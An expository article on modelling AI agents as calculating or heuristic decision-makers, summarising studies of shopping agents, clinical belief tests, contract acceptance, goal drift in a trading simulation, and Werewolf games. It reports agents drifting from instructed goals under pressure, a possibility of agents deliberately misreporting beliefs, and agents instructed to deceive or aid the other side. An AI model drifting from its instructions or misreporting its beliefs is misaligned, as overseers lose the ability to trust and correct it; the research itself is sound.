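# Modelling when AI agents follow their objectives and when they use shortcuts

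## Predicting an agent that sometimes calculates and sometimes takes shortcuts

A learned agent is a system that acquired its way of choosing actions through training rather than from hand-written rules. Familiar examples are language models that shop, book travel or negotiate for a user. Such an agent usually has a stated objective, meaning the goal that its instructions contain or that it reports as its own. Working out which action best serves that objective predicts the agent's choice some of the time. At other times the agent follows a simple rule that ignores most of the facts, as a person in a hurry might, or chooses as a person in a certain mood might. Economists and psychologists found the same mixture in people long ago and built models that combine both kinds of choice in one decision-maker. Researchers now fit models of this kind to AI agents.

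Language models make both kinds of choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies the narrowest case, in which a model must state its choice in a single token (the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a model produces at each step). These choices follow a standard rule from economics, under which each option has a utility and the model is more likely to choose options with higher utility. In some respects the models behave like textbook rational agents, but an option's position in the menu and the make-up of the menu also sway their choices. These two faults tend to occur together.

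In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models of that year a more lifelike task. Each agent compared two products in a mock online shop and put one in its cart, while the experimenters varied prices, ratings, viewing order and short persuasive lines, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. Among thirty people who chose between the same pairs, viewing order shifted the chance of picking a product by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the persuasive lines by 9.9. Some of the agents' shifts exceeded 90 points. Part of that gap is not a fault, because the agents had no instruction about price or quality in the main trials, and always taking the cheaper of two similar products is a sensible policy. Choosing a product based on which page the agent opened first is harder to defend.

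### Calculated choice

A company tells its purchasing agent to maximise profit, and a supplier offers a contract. The supplier is reliable with probability 0.7. Accepting yields +10 if the supplier is reliable and −20 if not; declining yields 0.

Expected utility theory ranks actions by the average value of their outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

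Let a be an action, o a possible outcome, p(o | a) the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) how good o is for the agent. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes the rational actor of economics as picking the action with the highest total of p(o | a) × u(o) across all outcomes. Accepting the contract is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1, so a profit-maximiser accepts. The margin is thin, since declining would be better if the probability of reliability were below two thirds.

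John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit the formula, for some set of utilities, whenever its preferences satisfy three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and its rankings must not be circular. No gamble may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change their order. An observer can therefore infer the utilities from the agent's choices, without relying on introspection or anyone's instructions. These inferred preferences are the weights on outcomes that best explain the observed choices under a given model, and they can differ from the stated objective.

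The other ingredient is belief: a probability that the agent assigns, or acts as if it assigns, to something it cannot observe. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose that reliable suppliers deliver late 10 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 60 per cent. After one late delivery, the probability that the supplier is reliable becomes

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

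and the value of accepting falls from +1 to −11.6. A punctual delivery would have raised the belief to 0.84 and the value to +5.2. The evidence changes what the agent thinks of the supplier and leaves untouched how much it cares about profit. That separation is what makes calculated choice tractable to model, and it is also what a shortcut tends to blur.

### Heuristics, affect and bounded rationality

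A heuristic is a choice rule that uses only part of the available information and does not compare expected utilities. For example, "Avoid suppliers after a failure" uses a single fact and leaves out the 0.7, the 10 and the 20. Such a rule can still do well, and *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) treats its accuracy as a matter for experiment. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) concludes that language models may have picked up human rules of this kind from human text. The models it tested treated gains and losses differently, as people do, to a degree that varied with the wording of the scenario. The paper takes this variation as proof that the models had not simply memorised the classic experiments, which is too strong, since different wordings could also lead a model to reproduce different memorised passages.

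Psychologists use "affect" to mean emotion and mood. Television footage of a plane crash can frighten viewers into overestimating the danger of their next flight, even though the accident statistics have hardly changed. In an AI system, an "affect-like state" is an internal representation that shifts choices as an emotion would in a person, though the term doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

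Heuristics matter because full calculation is demanding. Expected utility theory assumes that an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the gambler would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), looked for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have, which is the original idea of bounded rationality. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. The threshold rises if acceptable offers come easily and falls if they don't. Simon called this satisficing. He estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess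 game allow about 10²⁴ sequences, and found that a player looking for a good move rather than the best one could get by with fewer than 100.

Many economists came to use Simon's term "bounded rationality" differently, to mean optimising under constraints. The agent still maximises, but it takes into account the time, memory and computation it uses. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) credits the economist Roy Radner with separating such models from genuinely bounded ones. In *The rationality wars*, which he admits is partisan, Gigerenzer (2024) complains that proponents of the older theory took over the term. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) object to a similar confusion in computing.

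Simon had seen this possibility but doubted that it was useful. In an appendix, he showed that the best acceptance price for the house equals the amount the seller can expect from refusing today and setting the best prices from then on. But to compute that price, the seller needs nearly the whole probability distribution of future offers, which sellers seldom have. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a logical difficulty as well, which is that an agent that explicitly solved the constrained problem would face a harder calculation than an agent with no limits.

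Lieder and Griffiths, who favour the constrained version, answer this with bounded optimality, a standard from AI research under which a program is optimal if no other program that the same hardware could run would do better. A designer or a training process can then do the optimising in advance, and the agent merely runs the result. This removes the regress, but optimising under constraints and satisficing still lead to different behaviour. If search suddenly requires far more resources, an agent that optimises under constraints immediately cuts its search, while a satisficer carries on until experience has lowered its threshold.

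### What the agent does not know, and what the modeller does not know

An agent has incomplete information when it does not know some fact that affects the payoffs. The fact may concern the state of the world, such as whether the supplier's factory can produce the parts to specification. That does not depend on anybody's expectations, and a single probability captures what the agent needs to know about it.

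The fact may instead concern another player, for example the supplier's costs or strategy. Suppose a supplier could deliver good parts but gains by cutting corners whenever it expects no inspection. Its reliability then depends on whether it expects the buyer to inspect. A buyer that wants to calculate has to form a belief about that expectation, and the supplier may also be forming a belief about what the buyer expects.

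The modeller's ignorance about the agent is separate from ignorance about the factory or the supplier. Someone who knows everything about the factory and the supplier's intentions may still not know whether the purchasing agent acts on a belief of 0.7 or 0.6, or whether it consults any belief at all. Finding out requires more observations of the agent or an examination of its internals, not more data about suppliers. Even then the answer may not be unique because, as Lieder and Griffiths note, infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Confusing the two kinds of ignorance leads to errors. If the modeller uses 0.7 because the instructions contain that number, but the agent acts on 0.6, the modeller will wrongly infer that the agent dislikes losses.

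### One refusal, three explanations

The purchasing agent declines the contract. Accepting was worth +1, so the refusal needs an explanation, and at least three are available.

The agent may be acting on a different objective. Suppose it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, which is close to the average of 1.97 that a meta-analysis of human studies found, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Accepting is then worth 7 − 12 = −5. Any loss weight above about 1.17 would make accepting worth less than zero.

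The agent may instead want exactly what the company wants but be pessimistic. With a belief of 0.6, accepting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so declining is the right choice given that belief. The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief. It is zero here, but 1 for an agent that wants only profit, has a belief of 0.7 and declines anyway.

Finally, the agent may have refused without weighing anything, because this supplier's most recent delivery failed and the agent follows a rule of avoiding suppliers after a failure. The 0.7 must already account for that failure. Otherwise, the refusal could be sound Bayesian updating of the kind worked through above.

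These agents respond the same way to the original offer. If the rule-following agent accepts whenever the last delivery succeeded, three changes to the offer make their responses differ.

| Next offer | Counts losses double, believes 0.7 | Wants profit, believes 0.6 | Avoids suppliers after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted audit fixes reliability at 0.75; the last delivery failed | Declines (−2.5) | Accepts (+2.5) | Declines |
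| The possible loss shrinks from 20 to 8; the last delivery failed | Accepts (+2.2) | Accepts (+2.8) | Declines |
| Same odds and stakes as before; the last delivery succeeded | Declines (−5) | Declines (−2) | Accepts |

The last row works only if the overall record still supports the same 0.7, so that the order of successes and failures gives no information about the supplier. The explanations also call for different remedies, since better evidence would help the pessimistic agent but not one that ignores probabilities.

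A single refusal could also be a lapse, meaning a choice made at random regardless of the actions' values. Repeating the same offer helps show whether it was.

### The mixed model

Real agents need not fall wholly into one column of the table. The general mixed model assumes that a calculating component accounts for some choices and a heuristic component for the rest:

P(action) = w × P(calculated choice) + (1 − w) × P(heuristic choice)

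P(calculated choice) is the probability that the calculating component would pick the action in question, and P(heuristic choice) is the probability that the heuristic would. The mixture weight w is the probability that the calculating component makes the choice. The process that decides which component chooses is called arbitration, and w may be constant or change with the situation. An affect-like state might make the belief more pessimistic, increase the weight on losses, trigger a rule or lower w.

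Suppose the calculating component has weight w = 0.6 and uses softmax choice, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain. Suppose also that it accepts a contract worth +1 with probability 0.73. The heuristic never accepts after a failed delivery, so the agent then accepts with probability 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.44. After a successful delivery, the heuristic always accepts, which raises the agent's probability of accepting to 0.44 + 0.4 = 0.84.

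However, an acceptance rate of 44 per cent after failures does not show that w is 0.6. An agent that always calculates, with the same amount of noise but a belief of 0.66 instead of 0.7, would accept 45 per cent of the time, which is too close to tell the two agents apart. Their acceptance rates differ clearly when the last delivery is a success and the odds stay the same. The pure calculator still accepts 45 per cent of the time, while the mixed agent accepts 84 per cent of the time.

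The formula describes an agent's behaviour, not necessarily the computation that produces it. An agent with w = 0.6 might alternate between two processes, or it might have a single process whose choices happen to have those frequencies. The economist Milton Friedman defended models of this sort in 1953, arguing that people may behave as if they maximised utility without doing so. The single-token experiments are a clear example from AI. A language model uses a softmax rule to convert its internal scores for the possible tokens into probabilities, so its choice has the mathematical form of a noisy utility-maximiser's, whatever produced the scores. Only tests can show whether the scores behave like stable utilities and don't shift with the order of the menu.

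Because a mixture model specifies so little about mechanism, its predictions have to justify its use. A mixture with enough free parameters can reproduce almost any record of past choices, so the fair test is held-out prediction, which uses choices that were not used to fit the model. Utility models of human choice have a poor record on this test. Gigerenzer cites a 2014 review by a group of economists of fifty years of such models, which found no convincing evidence that they predicted better than naive alternatives.

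## Choosing from beliefs and utilities, with errors

The calculating component of a mixed model has to allow for mistakes. If it always took the action with the highest expected utility, one refusal of a contract worth +1 would refute it, and hardly any agent is that consistent. Softmax choice, which economists call the logit rule, gets round this by turning expected utilities into probabilities:

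P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

The sum runs over every available action b. The precision β sets how closely choices follow the values. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

With only two actions, the odds of choosing one over the other are exp(β × the difference in value). Accepting the supplier's contract is worth +1 and declining is worth 0, so at β = 0.5 the odds of accepting are 1.65 to 1, a probability of 0.62. (The 0.73 in the earlier example of a mixed agent corresponds to β = 1.) If the buyer then receives a reference that reliable suppliers are three times as likely to produce as unreliable ones, the odds that this supplier is reliable rise from 7:3 to 7:1, a belief of 0.875. Accepting is now worth 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 20 = 6.25, so the probability of accepting rises to 0.96, with β and the utilities unchanged.

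Softmax errors, unlike lapses, become rarer as the value lost increases. An agent that chooses at random one time in ten declines 5 per cent of good contracts, however much they are worth. A softmax chooser with β = 0.5 declines a contract worth +20 about once in 22,000 offers. Its average belief-action gap is the probability of the worse action times the value lost, which is 0.38 for the original contract and 0.26 after the reference. With two actions, this average never exceeds about 0.28/β, or 0.56 for β = 0.5, however much the actions differ in value.

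Utility has no natural unit, so an estimate of β depends on the scale chosen for utility. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. In *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, Lin, Yin and Liu (2026) likewise point out that choices identify only the ratio of utility to noise. An agent that cares little about profit but chooses carefully therefore looks the same as one that cares a great deal but chooses carelessly. Two agents' values of β can be compared only if their utilities are measured in a common unit, such as dollars.

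Softmax also has a known flaw. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions stays the same regardless of what other options are available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the supplier sends a second copy of the same contract, softmax counts it as a third option, and the probability of declining drops from 0.38 to 0.23 even though the buyer has nothing new to consider.

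### Two routes to the same formula

We can derive softmax by assuming that the agent maximises utility but that its utilities fluctuate. Each time it faces the choice, it adds a random shock to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the resulting probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, credit this result to E. Holman and A. A. J. Marley. The shocks can represent real fluctuation in the agent or whatever the modeller didn't measure.

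The other route has no shocks. The agent chooses a probability q(a) for each action, and choosing precisely is costly, so it maximises

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − (1/β) × Σ q(a) × ln q(a)

The second sum is the negative of entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the actions. It is zero when one action is certain and lowest when all are equally likely, so subtracting it favours spreading. At the best set of probabilities, a small increase in any q(a) must bring the same benefit λ, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another:

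EU(a) − (1/β) × (ln q(a) + 1) = λ

Solving for q(a) shows that it is proportional to exp(β × EU(a)), and requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives softmax. For the original contract at β = 0.5, always accepting scores 1 on this objective, tossing a fair coin scores 1.89, and accepting with probability 0.62 scores the maximum, 1.95.

The cost can be interpreted in several ways. It may be the effort of carrying out a choice carefully, or it may reflect hedging by an agent that is unsure of its own utilities. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss both readings. It may also be the cost of acquiring information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, proved that every random utility model with additive shocks makes the same predictions as some model of an agent with information costs, and vice versa. An observer who sees only the choices therefore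 cannot tell whether an agent is erratic or is limiting how much information it acquires.

When a language model answers in a single token, one source of noise is the temperature, which the user sets. The model divides its scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If the scores rose in proportion to expected utility, halving the temperature would double β. An estimate of precision therefore describes the model at the temperature used.

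### Other patterns of error

Entropy is only one possible cost. A perturbed utility maximiser chooses the probabilities that maximise expected utility minus some strictly convex cost C:

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

Strict convexity means that a blend of two sets of probabilities has a lower penalty than the average of their separate penalties, so there is always a single best set. *Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023), a paper on how drivers choose routes, notes that the class contains every random utility model with additive shocks. The class also contains agents that incur a penalty for departing from a default policy.

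The shape of the cost determines how errors depend on value. Lin and colleagues give formulas for three costs, and the table applies them to the supplier, using the same scale, 1/β = 2. The row for −11.6 shows the contract after a late delivery.

| Value of accepting | Entropy cost (softmax) | Quadratic cost (sparsemax) | Cauchy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11.6 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.11 |
| +1 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
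| +6.25 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.82 |

With the quadratic cost, mistakes disappear once the difference in value is large enough. A refusal at +6.25 then has probability zero. If even one is observed, standard maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, rules out any parameters that give it zero probability. With the Cauchy cost, bad mistakes remain fairly common. An analyst who assumes softmax when the agent's errors follow the Cauchy pattern may therefore mistake ordinary noise for lapses or for a heuristic. The shape of the cost can also matter for prediction. Lin and colleagues estimated the cost from Swissmetro, a data set of travel choices, and predicted held-out choices significantly better than softmax did.

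### Why utility must not depend freely on context

This model needs some restriction, because otherwise it can represent any behaviour as perfect utility maximisation. For example, a buyer might accept contracts only from suppliers whose names begin with a vowel. If its utility may depend on the supplier's name, the modeller can give accepting a utility of 1 for those names and 0 for the rest, with the reverse for declining. The buyer then counts as a perfect maximiser, even though its belief about reliability plays no part in its choices.

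Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, block it by requiring utility to depend only on the action and the true state of the world. Anything else the agent observes can affect the choice only through the agent's belief about that state. Fudenberg and colleagues need a similar restriction on the cost. Their cost is a sum of one term per option, and each term depends only on that option's probability. If the terms could also vary freely with the option and the menu, the additive form would rule nothing out. Under the restriction, an agent that chooses one product more often than another from one menu must do so from every menu that contains both. Some menu effects in language models break this rule.

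The restriction has a drawback, because a buyer might dislike dealing with late suppliers for its own sake, regardless of what lateness indicates about their reliability. An observer who sees only the buyer's choices cannot tell this dislike from a belief about reliability, because lateness and unreliability go together. Yamin and colleagues adopt the convention that whatever in the agent's decisions predicts the true state counts as part of its belief.

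### Two tests of a reported belief

A language model asked how likely a supplier is to be reliable will give a number, but that number may be unrelated to the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of whether an agent could be acting on the belief it reports. The tests don't require knowing the agent's utilities, and they use only its outputs, unlike attempts to decode beliefs from a model's internal activations.

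The sufficiency test checks whether the action gives information about the truth that the reported belief does not. Suppose a buyer assigns each of 100 suppliers a 0.7 probability of being reliable, and 70 of them are. A softmax buyer with β = 0.5 accepts about 62 of the 100 contracts. Because it has the same belief about every supplier, which ones it accepts is random, and about 70 per cent of both the accepted and the declined suppliers should be reliable. If instead 80 per cent of the accepted suppliers and only 54 per cent of the declined ones are reliable, the buyer's choices depend on information that its reported belief leaves out.

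This follows for every perturbed utility maximiser. A fixed belief determines the expected utilities and therefore the choice probabilities, and the random draw that picks the action does not depend on the supplier. The belief does not have to be accurate. If only half of the 100 suppliers were reliable, the buyer would still pass as long as the proportion was the same among those it accepted and those it declined. The argument also covers agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, so neither habit can explain a failure.

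However, passing proves little. An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes, because its actions contain no information. An agent that always declines also passes.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but still ambiguous. Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure as a sign that the agent knows more than it reports, though a heuristic can produce the same result. If failed deliveries predict unreliability, a buyer that reports 0.7 for every supplier and declines after a failed delivery will fail the test, even though it never formed a second, better estimate. Under the convention about tastes and beliefs, this rule counts as a hidden belief. The difference between a rule and a hidden estimate matters for a mixed model, and changing the stakes can again reveal it.

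The monotonicity test addresses the random agent's loophole by checking whether choices shift systematically as the reported belief rises. Let q be the choice probabilities at belief p, and q′ those at a higher belief p′. The agent prefers q to q′ when its belief is p, and q′ to q when its belief is p′. Adding the two comparisons cancels the costs, since each appears once on either side, and leaves

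(p′ − p) × Σ (q′(a) − q(a)) × d(a) ≥ 0

d(a) is how much better action a is when the state holds than when it does not. For accepting, d is 10 − (−20) = 30, and for declining it is 0. The inequality therefore means a buyer cannot become less likely to accept as it becomes more confident in the supplier. With three or more actions, the condition applies to the weighted total, so the probability of a middle option may rise and then fall.

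Because the test leaves utilities open, it searches for any set of values d that makes the total rise. It can therefore detect whether a belief guides action, but not whether the guidance is good. For example, a doctor who diagnosed a disease less often the more probable he thought it was would still pass, because his choices are consistent with a preference for wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent passes both tests, its reports and actions match those of some near-rational agent that really holds the reported belief. No further analysis of the same data could distinguish the two agents without assumptions about utility. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could still pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

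### Reported beliefs in four clinical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on medical diagnosis with models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's much smaller Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks used real data, on heart disease from hospital records and on diabetes from a large American telephone survey. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used probability models built by a specialist in paediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every query five times.

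For each case, a model estimated the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, where it could not see its estimate, it diagnosed the condition as present, diagnosed it as absent, or deferred. The separation matters because a model that has just written "80 per cent" may choose the option that fits that number.

All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test on a statistical measure of dependence between the action and the truth. To see how large the failures were, the researchers trained one predictor of the patient's true condition on the reported probability alone and another on both the probability and the action. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an amount clearly above zero in eight of the sixteen combinations. This comparison is more cautious than the dependence measure because it never splits repeated queries about one patient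 between the training and test data.

| Model | Average drop in error from adding the action (95% interval) | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which holds on average but not for every task. On heart disease, adding the action cut the error by 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. On diabetes, it made almost no difference for these three, but it cut Llama's error by about 30 per cent. Anyone who wants to use a model's reported probabilities to explain its decisions would have to check them for each task.

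Poor calibration does not explain the failures. When the researchers rescaled the reported probabilities to match actual frequencies, the dependence remained and was often larger than before. This is roughly what one should expect, because rescaling cannot add information that the decision reflects but the reported belief omits, and the method they used can lose information by merging neighbouring values.

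The monotonicity margin in the table is calculated by sorting the reported probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and taking the smallest step between neighbouring groups, with the values d chosen to make this step as large as possible. A positive margin means that choices moved consistently in one direction. The margin was clearly above zero in nine of the sixteen combinations, compatible with zero in six, and clearly below zero only for Llama on fever, at −0.011. The diabetes task was the weakest, with an average margin of 0.010 and no model clearly above zero.

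Llama's results on colic show why both tests are needed. It had the largest monotonicity margin, 0.266, and also the strongest dependence between action and truth. Its reported probability influenced its choices, but those choices also reflected much that the probability left out.

Two further checks tested the beliefs themselves. A rational agent's belief about a patient should not depend on how the answer will be used. When the researchers told the models that they would score the probabilities by squared error, Llama's answers changed by 0.22 on a typical case, more than twice their usual variation between repeats. The other models' answers changed about as much as they did between repeats. All the models did worse on the second check, a rule of probability that requires the estimate for a patient to equal the weighted average of the estimates after learning some further fact, such as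 the patient's age group. They typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do better here. An agent can therefore act fairly consistently on beliefs that are inconsistent with each other.

### Contracts that a model may not be able to fulfil

Yamin's clinical prompts set no payoffs, so there was no way to tell which decision was best. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) supplied payoffs in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They told the models to maximise profit, which means accepting a contract whenever the chance of success exceeds one half.

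Each series had nine contracts, and the model could see its earlier decisions and results. The researchers picked tasks that all the models could solve and tasks that none could, then arranged them in all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable, so each contract had a 50 per cent chance of being solvable. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

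All the models were overconfident. Even after failing, they still predicted success on more than half of the tasks, despite instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its ability to tell which tasks it could solve was already better than chance and did not improve, but it began accepting only the contracts where it was more confident of success.

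Barkan and colleagues then examined whether the decisions made sense given the probabilities that the models reported. For each level of accumulated profit w, they looked for a threshold probability above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions of every model. From the thresholds they worked out utilities, using the fact that a maximiser at its threshold p is indifferent between the gamble and its current position:

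p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Utility rose with profit for every model, and the researchers concluded that the models were approximately rational, with some aversion to risk.

The thresholds are good evidence that reported confidence and decisions go together. The utilities add less than they seem to, because any model with thresholds between 0 and 1 would show utility rising with profit. Rearranging the equation shows that each additional dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before, and this ratio is positive for any such threshold. The thresholds also come from the same decisions that they account for, so the fit is not a held-out prediction. In this experiment, the model wrote its probability and then its decision in a single reply, which makes agreement between them easier than in the clinical tasks.

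A high threshold could reflect aversion to risk, or a gap between the confidence a model reports and the confidence it acts on. If risk aversion alone explained a threshold of 0.7, each dollar would be worth only 0.43 as much as the one before, which is a strong aversion. But a model that cared only about profit would have the same threshold if it acted on a confidence of 0.5 when it reported 0.7. Such a gap could also explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its reported confidence. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that reported confidence may differ from whatever guides the decision, and they point out that it predicts decisions well, but it would predict them just as well if the model consistently discounted its own reports.

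The models' decisions are not erratic under either interpretation. This experiment, which covered models from 2024 and 2025 with hidden reasoning switched off, suggests that the models lost money mainly because they overestimated their chances. The supplier example shows that overestimation can cause larger losses than noisy choice. Suppose the supplier's true reliability is 0.5, so that accepting is worth −5, but the buyer believes the supplier's reliability is 0.7. Accepting then leaves no belief-action gap. At β = 0.5, the buyer accepts 62 per cent of the time and loses 3.1 per offer on average. Raising β to 5 almost eliminates the buyer's errors of choice but increases its average loss to nearly 5.

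## Which objective the agent acts on

To use the softmax formula, a modeller has to specify the agent's utility. For the purchasing agent, the obvious choice is profit, because that is what the company asked for. Choosing profit assumes that the agent acts on the goal in its instructions.

The stated objective can mean either the instructed objective, which comes from the agent's instructions, or the reported objective, which the agent names when asked what it is trying to do. These two may differ, and the agent's inferred preferences may match neither. The company might tell the agent to maximise profit, and the agent might report that it is doing so, while its choices show it giving up $300 to avoid each day of delay. Only the inferred preferences belong in the formula, but estimating them takes many observed choices. Obtaining an instruction or a report takes almost no effort, so it is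 useful to know how well either can stand in for the inferred preferences.

### Drift away from instructions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far agents stray from an instructed objective during a long task. Four language models from 2024 each managed a simulated stock portfolio. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received prices and news and could buy and sell shares. Its instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. One group of stocks suited each goal, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was pursuing.

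In some runs, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 quarters, but it was never told to change. In others, the instructions made low emissions the main goal but told the agent to pursue profit first, for example until the fund's assets passed $5 billion. The agent then had to notice that it had reached the target and switch to the emissions goal.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no switch:

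Drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its instructed objective. If the share is 80 per cent in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, the drift is 0.2. A separate score measures drift through inaction as the increase, from baseline to test, in the share of the final portfolio that remains in the wrong stocks. Both scores count negative differences as zero, so random variation between runs pushes the averages slightly above zero.

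Under pressure, drift through actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructed objective was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other objective. The added wording is more emphatic, and it also rules out a compromise. A manager whose instructions mention only profit might reasonably give some weight to stakeholders who keep writing about emissions, so part of the measured drift may come from a sensible reading of a vague instruction.

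The runs with a switch used the stricter wording, and the models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no drift through actions in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku put nearly all its new money into the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the stocks it already held. A tendency to leave things as they are explains this pattern better than a new profit goal does, since an agent pursuing profit would also buy profitable stocks.

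Two further experiments tested possible causes of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with filler of equal length mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings caused drift that increased with the number of strings. An agent that keeps producing gibberish is copying its past replies rather than following a new objective. The models most prone to this also tended to drift most in the original task, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

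They also asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the runs that combined a switch with pressure. Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, GPT-4o named one less often than Haiku, and GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. The stated goals therefore matched behaviour fairly well across the four models. But each agent could see its own trading record when it answered, so it may have inferred a goal from its trades rather than reported one that had guided them.

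### Instructions to be selfish or to change sides

Language models have a reputation for being cooperative, so an instruction to be selfish may not take full effect. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested this with a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Three copies of a model played ten rounds, and in each round every player either kept 10 units or contributed them to a pool. The game multiplied the pool by a factor r and divided it equally among all three players, whether or not they had contributed.

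With r = 2, a player who contributes 10 adds 20 to the pool and gets back 6.67 of it, losing 3.33. If all three players contribute 10, each gains 10. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff but raises the group's total.

When the instructions described the players as selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku still contributed about 2 per cent of the time and Mistral Large about 1 per cent, while GPT-4o never contributed. Huynh and colleagues attribute Claude's contributions to cooperative tendencies from training that the instruction does not fully override. These rates are too low to support that explanation, because a purely selfish agent that chose at random 4 per cent of the time would also contribute 2 per cent of the time.

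All three models contributed more as r increased, which might look like concern for the group. Yet a purely selfish agent that makes softmax errors would do the same, because its contributions become less costly:

| Multiplier r | Change in own payoff from contributing | Gain to each player if all contribute | Selfish softmax agent contributes (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −6.33 | 1 | 4% |
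| 2.0 | −3.33 | 10 | 16% |
| 2.9 | −0.33 | 19 | 46% |

In the cooperative condition, the prompt described the players as cooperative but still told them to maximise their personal payoff, so neither contributing nor keeping the money would clearly disobey it.

The same study included a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the amounts by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more at low stakes and Mistral Large defected more at high stakes. Only Mistral's response fits a selfish softmax agent, whose choices follow its payoffs more closely as the stakes rise. However, the paper describes the amounts as payoffs in one place and as penalties in another, and which option is selfish depends on which description is right, so the results are weak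 evidence about the objective the models acted on.

Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, gives clearer evidence that instructions can change what an agent does. Two werewolves secretly eliminate one player each night, and during the day everyone debates and votes to expel a suspect. The six villagers include a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, told one player to help its own team, to care only about staying alive, or to help the other side. Each combination of model, role and objective had 30 games. The doctor's choices at night changed substantially:

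| Model | Protects itself: help own team | Protects itself: stay alive | Protects itself: help other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |
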